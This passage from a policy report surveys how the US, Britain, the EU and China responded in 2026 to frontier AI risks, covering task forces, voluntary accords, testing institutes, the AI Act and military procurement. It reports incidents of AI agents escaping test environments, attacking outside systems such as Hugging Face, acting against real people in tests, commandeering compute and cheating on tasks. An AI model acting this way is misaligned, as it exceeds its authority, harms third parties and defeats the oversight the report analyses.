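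The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could make the promises slightly more enforceable, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. A signatory that advertised an audit it had never commissioned might face a case, but one that carried out a weak audit and described it accurately would not.

The accord does not set terms for the government's own use of these models. Its monitoring layer may also not reach some of the most sensitive deployments, such as the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov, which Anthropic cannot see. A company could comply fully with the accord and not know that a model on a classified network had begun to misbehave. Executives from Microsoft and Palantir, which both sell software to the armed forces, attended the meeting but did not sign.

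### The Super Intelligence Force and the investigators

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology lead, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other members include Defense Secretary Hegseth and, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026), Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent.

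Several members know the technology business, but from the commercial side. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* reports that Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, and that Michael was Uber's chief business officer. Clayton is a lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the Force recommended stricter tests before fielding, it would be asking two of its own members, Hegseth and Michael, to slow down.

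Under its charter, as quoted in Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'*, the Force must plan for "SI-enabled threats to our society" while preventing overregulation that would stifle innovation. It must also look for ways to improve the government's response "under existing authorities", a phrase that discourages members from proposing new powers. The Force will review how agencies learn of breaches, jailbreaks and other failures of AI systems, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). That review addresses a weakness exposed over the summer, since agencies cannot contain an AI agent if nobody reports it to them.

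The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government's role should be. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days are counted from Trump's announcement, or on 12 February if they are counted from 15 October, by which time the Force had formally adopted its charter, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Both dates fall after December, so the lack of a report that month is not evidence of how seriously the Force's members take the risk.

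In October the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its members met again in November to discuss attacks by autonomous agents. An instruction from the heads of the FTC and the intelligence agencies carries weight with companies that want government contracts, but it is not a legal duty with a deadline and a penalty, so a company that reported a breach two months late would have broken no new rule.

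Clayton has said he does not want to pause the development of more advanced models. He told CNBC that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He compared AI with aviation, where the country promoted both flying and safety, and with the SEC, which promotes investment and protects investors.

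The comparisons with aviation and financial auditing both weigh against a voluntary approach. An airline may not carry passengers in an aircraft that regulators have not certified, and a listed company must publish audited accounts. Liability law works mainly after an accident, when a court can make the company pay. It gives companies a reason to prevent harm they could afford to compensate, but a company has no more to lose from a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over than from ordinary bankruptcy.

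Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios, the inquiry was under way before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so that disclosure cannot have prompted it. Under a memorandum of 13 October, a Justice Department task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The memorandum addresses misuse by foreign states, criminals and companies. The task force is also meant to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

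| Response | Does it bind developers? | Who enforces it | Risk it addresses | Effect on the government's own use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 | No | The White House, over agencies only | Misuse in cyberattacks | Stronger cyber defence and wider access to frontier models |
| White House Accord | No | Company boards, with auditors the companies choose | Cyber, biological and chemical dangers; unintended hacking | None stated |
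| Order on the term "Super Intelligence" | No | The White House, over agencies only | None | Changes the wording of official documents |
| FTC inquiry | Under existing law | The FTC and the courts | AI safety, in terms not yet public | None stated |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | Nobody; it advises and coordinates | Misuse, breaches and system failures | No limit announced |
| Justice Department task force | Under existing law | Prosecutors and the courts | Misuse | None stated |

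### Whether the executive changed course

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls the June order a "marked change" from Trump's largely hands-off approach, and there is good evidence that the White House was responding to concrete danger. The AI order Trump signed in January 2025 named no catastrophic risk. Less than two months after Mythos appeared, he had the NSA measuring how dangerous new models were. After agents then broke into real systems, he asked companies to prevent such break-ins in the next text he signed, and his task force took up the late reporting of incidents.

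A more sceptical reader would point out how little these measures require. The White House cut early access from 90 days to 30 after industry objected, and kept it voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration has been firmer about terminology. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump's Order 14434, issued on 29 September, tells agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) reports that he announced in late November that the SEC would soon make the term mandatory. If the SEC does so, listed companies will be subject to a binding federal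 rule on AI terminology before there is one on AI testing.

Electoral politics alone might also explain the accord and its timing. Trump signed it five weeks before the midterm elections, in which AI was a leading issue, and The Straits Times describes the new name as part of an attempt to improve the technology's poor public image. But a White House that cared only about voters would have had less reason to set up the NSA's classified testing process, whose results the public will never see, so that process looks like a response to the danger itself.

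The evidence fits a narrower change than either reading suggests. New facts changed which dangers the White House named and, for cyberattacks, what agencies did. The White House still held that developers should decide for themselves whether to cooperate. Trump ruled out mandatory licensing in June, when the known danger was misuse. After July he had evidence of a different danger, that companies had failed to control their own agents, and he again chose a voluntary arrangement with those companies.

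Officials could have reasons for this besides indifference. Nobody yet has a reliable test for whether an agent will try to escape, and a licence based on a poor test might give false comfort. Officials may also be waiting for the Force's report. These are good arguments against hasty licensing, but weaker ones against small measures. Requiring developers to tell the government within three days when an agent breaches an outside system would not delay any release or depend on new science. Trump would probably need Congress to impose this requirement on every developer, but he could have agencies write it into their own AI contracts, as they already do with the term allowing any lawful use. The absence of such a requirement, like the omission of a one-week safeguard from an approval, suggests that the people in charge think the risk is small or care a great deal about not placing demands on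 developers.

None of the published responses included an instruction for agencies to limit or retest models they were already using. The companies whose agents had broken out kept supplying the government. The White House treated the incidents mainly as a problem in the companies' laboratories and on networks that attackers might target, and much less as evidence about the agents its own departments were buying.

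### Congress after the midterm elections

Congress could make voluntary measures mandatory, and its leadership will change in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined AI with data centres, many of those voters may have been thinking of electricity bills.

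The bill most closely related to the summer's events is the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. After the election, Trahan began revising it to expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The new version would override state AI laws only where they are less strict, so California or New York could still demand more of developers. The administration, by contrast, has tried to reduce what states may demand. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

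Other proposals go further. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the authority to halt deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk, a power that CAISI lacks. Crowell & Moring report interest from both parties in mandatory kill switches and a ban on superintelligence. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate serious failures of AI systems and inform Congress's response. The caucus would depend on its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies, so, like the White House, it would have difficulty learning what a company prefers not to disclose.

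Democrats cannot pass such a law alone if Trump opposes it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 Republicans in a full House and 11 in the Senate. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and Democrats have 56. House Democrats also disagree about who should write the rules, since some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI that would take work from their committees. Before the outgoing Congress ends, members are more likely to restrict the sale of advanced chips to China than to regulate American developers.

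The changes that Politico describes in the FRONTIER Act all concern companies. A developer might have to report that its agent had broken out of a laboratory, but a government department running the same agent on its own network could still decide what to tell Congress. A rule about the government's own agents is more likely to come from the defence bill, which proposes keeping records of failures and near misses in military AI.

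## Britain and the European Union

The European Union already has the kind of law that Congress is considering, which binds developers but leaves out much of what governments do themselves. Its AI Act makes companies assess the risk that people will lose control of the most capable models, but exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Britain has no such law, but its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release, and its prime minister said in November 2026 that AI could outrun human control.

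### What AISI tests and who hears about it

AISI opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), writes in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it has over a hundred technical staff. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others let it examine models early under voluntary agreements, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Narayan says only the United States has comparable access to Western companies' models.

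The testers examine whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, break into computers, or evade human oversight. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off so that testers can measure what a model could do for someone who had got round them. This method carries risks. In one cyber test in July 2026, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and AISI published an account a week after noticing. Its researchers also study what they call cheating, in which a model breaks the rules of a task to complete it. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), they think more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

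In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). He told it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The subjects he dropped had little to do with catastrophic risk, although critics saw the new name as a retreat from safety. AISI continued to work on the risk of losing control of AI systems, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund, with foreign and corporate partners, for research on making AI systems behave as people intend.

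AISI reports its results to ministers and to developers, who may fix any faults. On 29 November 2026, its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them, though they called this judgement highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

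According to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026), the directors also wrote in the letter that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, so governments may learn late what those models can do. They conceded that much of their evidence came from the developers' own estimates and that a shortage of computing power could slow progress.

Burnham repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee the next day and had the letter published that afternoon. Thus British officials learned of a risk and the head of government found it credible. These are the first two steps by which concern could change a decision.

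### No power to stop a release or a purchase

AISI cannot block the release of a model. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises a report by the Commons business committee, which found in November 2026 that AISI depends on companies' cooperation. The committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to access models or halt unsafe development. AISI also cannot veto government purchases, so a department can buy a model that AISI has never seen or one that did badly in its tests.

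AISI's access to American models also depends on the US government. The Trump administration temporarily blocked testers outside the United States from examining new ones. In October, Narayan announced that AISI had resumed testing them, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). A British law could require companies that sell in Britain to submit their models for testing, but it could not stop an American president from forbidding it.

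The committee wants a separate regulator that could delay or prohibit deployment and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the ministers' decision. Companies volunteer information to AISI partly because it cannot punish them, and they might tell it less if it could, which is a good reason to keep it separate from the regulator.

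### From a manifesto promise to one clause

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025), but the government had not done so by the end of November 2026. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September, published after the summer's breakouts by AI agents, listed no frontier AI bill. A day later, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support a backbencher's bill to prohibit superintelligence but were "exploring" narrower measures.

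Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called on 14 September for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). The committee's main concern was human rights, so its call is weaker evidence of alarm about catastrophic risk than the business committee's.

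Ministers' language changed faster than the law. In May 2026, Narayan named AISI, a private industry of AI testers and "robust regulation at the point of use" as the government's means of ensuring responsible development, just before an MP asked him about warnings of existential threats, as Westminster Brief records. In August he told Reuters that he would consider compulsory testing before deployment if public safety required it, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In October he told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Burnham then called for an international agreement that humans must always remain in control of AI, and said he would chair a new cabinet committee on it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

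Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the October speech brought "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports. A week later the government partly addressed her objection by tabling an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is intended to help prevent AI-related cyber incidents by finding out how they happen, and secondary legislation will set out the details.

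Commentators disagree about how much the clause would do. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks it is too weak, because it lets the government gather information only after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent and leaves the reporting of near misses voluntary. Miller works for a firm with a stake in AI agent monitoring, but he also reports that the minister, asked in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, said he might have to write with an answer. The power would be useful for investigating an accident, but neither Smith nor Miller suggests that ministers could use it to stop a deployment.

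In May, Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* described an amendment that would have given the government a stronger power, letting it shut down data centres or AI systems posing a catastrophic risk. Operators could have challenged the order in the High Court. The government later rejected the idea of a kill switch, which Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says could work only with international agreement. That is true of a model running on foreign servers, but less so of an agent in a British data centre.

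Britain has been more willing to spend money. The autumn 2026 Budget gave AISI another £120 million and put £165 million into defences against AI-assisted biological threats, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). This spending addresses catastrophic hazards more directly than most American measures do.

### How the government uses AI itself

The same ministers want departments to use more AI. In its *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026), the government says it wants Britain to be the fastest adopter in the G7, and argues that people will adopt AI only if they trust it to be safe. On that view, AISI's work supports deployment, and a minister could fund it generously without intending to delay or block any system.

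In his October speech Narayan also ordered the "urgent use" of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems before attackers do. There is a good case for this, since earlier pilots found and fixed more than 1,000 such weaknesses. But an agent that searches a ministry's network for flaws needs wide access to it, which increases the damage it could do if it exceeded its instructions. After a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry in November, Burnham ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. He said AI tools had probably enabled the attack, but his announcement did not include an instruction to retest or restrict the models that departments already run. The cyber bill would not cover government services by default, and ministers have promised only to review whether it should.

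Agreements with AI companies also combine testing with adoption. Kyle announced one with Anthropic on the day he renamed AISI. Another, signed with OpenAI in July 2025, covered sharing technical information with AISI and finding uses for OpenAI's models across government, including in defence and security. Neither was legally binding. The new biosecurity laboratory will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such help gives ministers another reason to stay on good terms with companies they may need to restrain, though it need not influence AISI's judgement.

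### The Ministry of Defence

Defence policy has moved in the same direction. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, led by outside experts, made greater use of AI and autonomy an immediate priority for the armed forces, and the government accepted all 62 of its recommendations. The review proposed building a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, and ministers committed more than £1 billion to it. The web is meant to shorten the time between seeing a target and striking it, which could also speed up a crisis.

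The ministry's own rules are more cautious. In its 2022 AI policy, the ministry sets out five principles, on human impact, responsibility, understanding, bias and reliability, and opposes autonomous weapons that lack "context-appropriate human involvement". In a companion strategy, it promises that people will keep political control of nuclear weapons however the armed forces use AI. In November 2024 the ministry turned the principles into an internal directive, JSP 936. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, project teams must assess risks from design to disposal, and riskier systems need approval at a more senior level.

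Unlike the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, JSP 936 covers every kind of AI. A British version of the network-defence agent that Adams, Baker and Clark approved would therefore need a documented risk assessment. But the ministry assesses its own projects and can approve them without asking AISI. JSP 936 is also a policy the ministry can change, so nobody outside the ministry could use it to stop a system.

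In January 2025 the Commons defence committee complained that the Ministry of Defence had achieved less with AI than its rhetoric suggested. The committee blamed a lack of skills, data and urgency, none of which has to do with catastrophic risk.

### What the AI Act requires of developers

The EU did the opposite, legislating before it had a testing body as experienced as AISI. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause to public health, safety, security or society. Harm can meet this definition without being catastrophic, but the Act's preamble mentions biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and unintended problems of control.

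The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how to do this. Developers may follow it or show in another way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception,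 self-replication and resistance to changed goals among the possible sources.

For each risk, the developer defines levels of danger in advance and states which are unacceptable. It then tests the model, usually with outside evaluators as well, and sends the Commission a report. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead. This requirement resembles the rule in Biden's framework that agencies should not use a system that failed its tests, but has the weakness that each developer sets its own threshold. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself out of the developer's systems, within five.

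These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is less clear how the law applies to agents that misbehave before release, as OpenAI's did, because most of its duties apply to models placed on the European market.

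### Why armed forces are exempt

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. The Commission's first draft in 2021 exempted only military systems. Member states, with France among the most insistent, widened the exemption during negotiations.

Governments defended the AI Act's exemption for military and national security uses by arguing that the EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The Act's preamble adds that international law is a better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. Governments also had practical reasons, since few would want the Commission's inspectors to read their targeting software or learn what their intelligence services could do. Civil liberties groups replied that a government could escape the Act by calling a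 surveillance system a matter of national security. Both sides were arguing mainly about sovereignty and rights, so the exemption is weak evidence of whether governments thought military AI could cause a catastrophe.

The Act's military exemption does not cover every frontier model sold to armies. A company that sells one model to both banks and armies must still meet the Act's duties for it, so the army gets a product whose developer has had to assess the risk of loss of control. A version built only for military customers might be exempt. In either case, the Act does not govern how the army uses the system.

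A protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before adopting it. The European Defence Fund may not fund lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control over the choice of target. Both rules concern only weapons, so neither covers chatbots. A British minister called the Council of Europe's convention on AI really important in a Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), but the convention excludes national defence.

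### France as an example

In 2019 France's defence minister, Florence Parly, said France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine acting beyond human control. The armed forces ministry's ethics committee advised in 2021 that France should renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons, which could change their own operating rules without human involvement. The committee would allow partly autonomous weapons if commanders set their targets and limited where and when they could operate, and if the weapons could not alter their rules of engagement. This last condition directly addresses loss of control, at least for weapons.

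The ministry also wants to adopt AI quickly. It set up an agency for defence AI in 2024, and in January 2026 it announced an agreement giving the armed forces access to models from Mistral, a French developer that signed the EU's code. Buying from a French company reduces dependence on American suppliers.

| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers assess loss of control? | No; AISI tests models with their consent | Yes, for the most capable models |
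| Who can stop a release on safety grounds? | Nobody has a specific power to | The European Commission |
| Who can stop a defence ministry fielding a model? | The ministry and its ministers | Each national government |

European governments gave up little by passing their AI law, since most of the developers it restricts are American and it exempts their own armed forces. Britain has funded AI testing but has not accepted a limit on its own use of AI. It could accept one without passing a law or waiting for the G20. A prime minister can instruct the Ministry of Defence to obtain an AISI test before it fields a frontier model as an agent, and to explain its decision in writing to the new cabinet committee if it goes ahead after a bad result.

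## China

China's leaders have spoken more openly than the White House about the danger of losing control of AI, and companies there must register a chatbot with the state before offering it to the public. But the registration tests deal mostly with political content and everyday harms. The rules also don't cover the armed forces, which want AI that speeds up targeting and command.

### Warnings in official texts

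In April 2025 the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, held a study session on AI. President Xi Jinping told them that the technology brought "unprecedented" risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems to monitor it, give early warning and respond to emergencies. He also spent much of the session on catching up, calling for chips and software that did not depend on foreign suppliers and for wide use of AI in industry. Two months earlier, the party and the government had revised the national emergency response plan to list AI safety alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. That gives emergency planners a reason to think about AI, but the plan is a general one and does not include instructions for containing a runaway agent.

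The most detailed text is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 released on 15 September 2025. TC260 is a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call TC260 the country's most influential AI standards body and read the new edition as a sign of growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

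The first edition of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, raised the possibility of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with people for control. In the second edition, the committee made preventing loss of control a governing principle and referred to runaway risks that threaten human survival. It also warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the other main change as a finer classification of risks, with principles for grading them. The grade depends on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread.

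Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in a commentary on the regulator's website, according to China Daily. He wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who promises AI *anquan* may be thinking of an agent that nobody can shut down, a data leak or a rumour that embarrasses the party. The passages on human survival are specific enough to make clear which meaning is intended, but many shorter statements are not.

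China does well on the first test set out at the start, naming the risk. The public text of NSPM-11 contains nothing as direct. But the framework is guidance, and no company has to prove anything under it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator uses the committee's updates to keep its influence over AI policy, which is a bureaucratic motive for writing about new dangers and has little to do with fearing them. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding and commits the state to monitoring AI risks and supervising safety, but it leaves the content of that supervision to later rules.

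### Registration before release

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require AI services offered to the public to undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration if they can shape public opinion. In practice, this covers almost any popular chatbot. The company offering the chatbot prepares at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Officials can run their own tests before they accept the registration.

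China's rules for generative AI mostly concern what the model writes. They forbid content that undermines the state and require respect for "core socialist values". The accompanying standard also covers discrimination, breaches of commercial rules, violations of other people's rights and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A 2023 draft of that standard told companies to watch for systems that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but set no pass mark for any of these.

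An agent could therefore answer every political question faultlessly and still be prone to leaving its test environment. The rules also exempt research and internal use that does not reach the public, and the EU's law has a similar gap. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a Chinese agent that did the same would not yet have had to be registered.

| Measure | Force | Political control and everyday harms | Catastrophic hazards |
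|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of public AI services | Binding | Its main subject | Only indirectly, by letting officials hold back a service |
| Testing standard for generative AI | Used for registration | Banned content, discrimination, inaccuracy | Mentioned in a draft, without a pass mark |
| Framework 2.0 | Guidance | Social stability, misuse of open models | Loss of control; knowledge of weapons |
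| Emergency response plan | Instructs officials | Not its purpose | AI emergencies in general |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding | Network security | Risk monitoring, in general terms |

Still, Chinese officials can keep a chatbot off the market, a power that CAISI lacks. The Cyberspace Administration could add a test for escape attempts or weapons knowledge to a procedure that companies already follow. It first built the procedure around speech, which is good evidence of its priorities in 2023, though the framework suggests that some of its experts have since come to consider a wider range of risks.

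The state's civilian use of AI has expanded quickly. Many local governments installed models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% adoption by 2027. Under guidance issued in October 2025, government offices should use large models as assistants, guard against invented answers and keep secrets out of systems not cleared for them. These are sensible precautions against ordinary faults, similar to those an American agency would take with a chatbot. An official could follow all of them without considering loss of control.

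### What the armed forces want to buy

The best public evidence about the People's Liberation Army (PLA) comes from its procurement requests. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published between 1 January 2023 and 31 December 2024. It concentrates on technology for command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

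The PLA sought AI for every domain of warfare. It wanted better sensors, software to merge data from many sources, and decision support systems, which analyse a situation and suggest what a commander should do. Some of these systems would draw on open sources to inform strategic decisions, and others would help with tactical ones, including the choice of targets. According to CSET, the aim is to speed up decisions and make operations more precise. The Pentagon's January strategy has much the same aim for its own agents.

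Decision support systems leave the decision with a person, at least formally, so these purchases are compatible with everything Chinese leaders have said about human control. They also expose the PLA to the kind of error behind the false report about the Chinese ship. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, says the PLA hopes to win by acting faster than its enemies. He thinks commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must stay with people. The danger he describes is plausible, but he adds that nobody has yet worked out many concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war.

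Procurement notices are a much weaker guide to safety. A buyer who advertises for a targeting tool describes what the tool should do, and may leave the acceptance tests to the contract or a restricted annex. If a notice has no shutdown clause, the PLA may not care about shutdown, or it may put such clauses elsewhere. The sample is also skewed, because the most sensitive programmes are the least likely to appear in an open tender. The notices record what the PLA asked for in 2023 and 2024, but not what suppliers delivered or whether it worked. CSET has since drawn on PLA procurement documents in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026), so its researchers have a policy argument to make from this evidence, but that gives no reason to doubt what the notices contain.

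Chinese military writers are less confident in military AI than the procurement lists suggest. Sam Bresnick, who co-wrote the study, had earlier reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. He found defence experts arguing that technical problems could stop China from getting the full benefit of military AI. Such doubts give officers a reason to keep a person in charge of a system, but they are about performance, as is Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons. The articles also show what experts could publish, which may differ from what commanders believe or order.

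China's diplomats have been more explicit about control, but in terms that place few limits on the PLA. In 2018 they told the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons that an unacceptable weapon would have five features: it would be lethal, act with no human involvement from start to finish, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Being impossible to stop and learning beyond human expectations describe loss of control almost exactly. But a weapon would need all five features to be unacceptable, so one with an off switch would not qualify. China could therefore support a ban on this basis and still build nearly any weapon an army might want. In a 2021 paper on military AI, China went further and asked states to keep weapon systems under human control, but did not say how much control would be enough.

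### Beijing and the runaway agents

China and the United States had decided to talk about AI before most of the incidents of 2026 became known. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Anthropic's Mythos model had by then made the cyber threat vivid, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted to keep such models away from "non-state actors". Both governments could share that aim without admitting doubt about their own systems.

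After the attack on Hugging Face, Chinese commentary turned to agents acting by themselves. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to state television, drew on people close to the Chinese negotiators to set out three subjects for the talks in *What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?* It said the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should then settle which escapes to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. The third subject was a wider discussion with more countries. The second is stricter than anything in the White House Accord because it includes a consequence for failing to report.

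In China, a team linked to the technology company Alibaba reported in a technical paper that an agent it was training had reached outside its test environment and used computing power for a purpose nobody had given it. The harm was small, and it is not clear what regulators did about the incident.

Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and most other network operators to do so within four. This requirement could cover some AI incidents. If an AI agent broke into a power company's network, the company would have to report it. The developer whose agent escaped is less clearly covered, unless its own network was also affected. Even so, the requirement is much firmer than the Super Intelligence Force's request to American companies.

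### Two accounts of the dialogue

When Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, he proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other of AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first AI dialogue had taken place during the trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. In the Oval Office that same day, Xi asked for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

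The two governments then described the result differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and said the leaders had agreed on the new term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry kept using the term "AI". Its spokesman said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to Washington (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026).

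| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Avoid misunderstandings, share ways of testing models, keep human judgement in control, warn of serious incidents | Exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the UN as the main forum |
| Military AI (November) | Both leaders agreed that humans must stay involved | Xi asked that AI always remain under human control |

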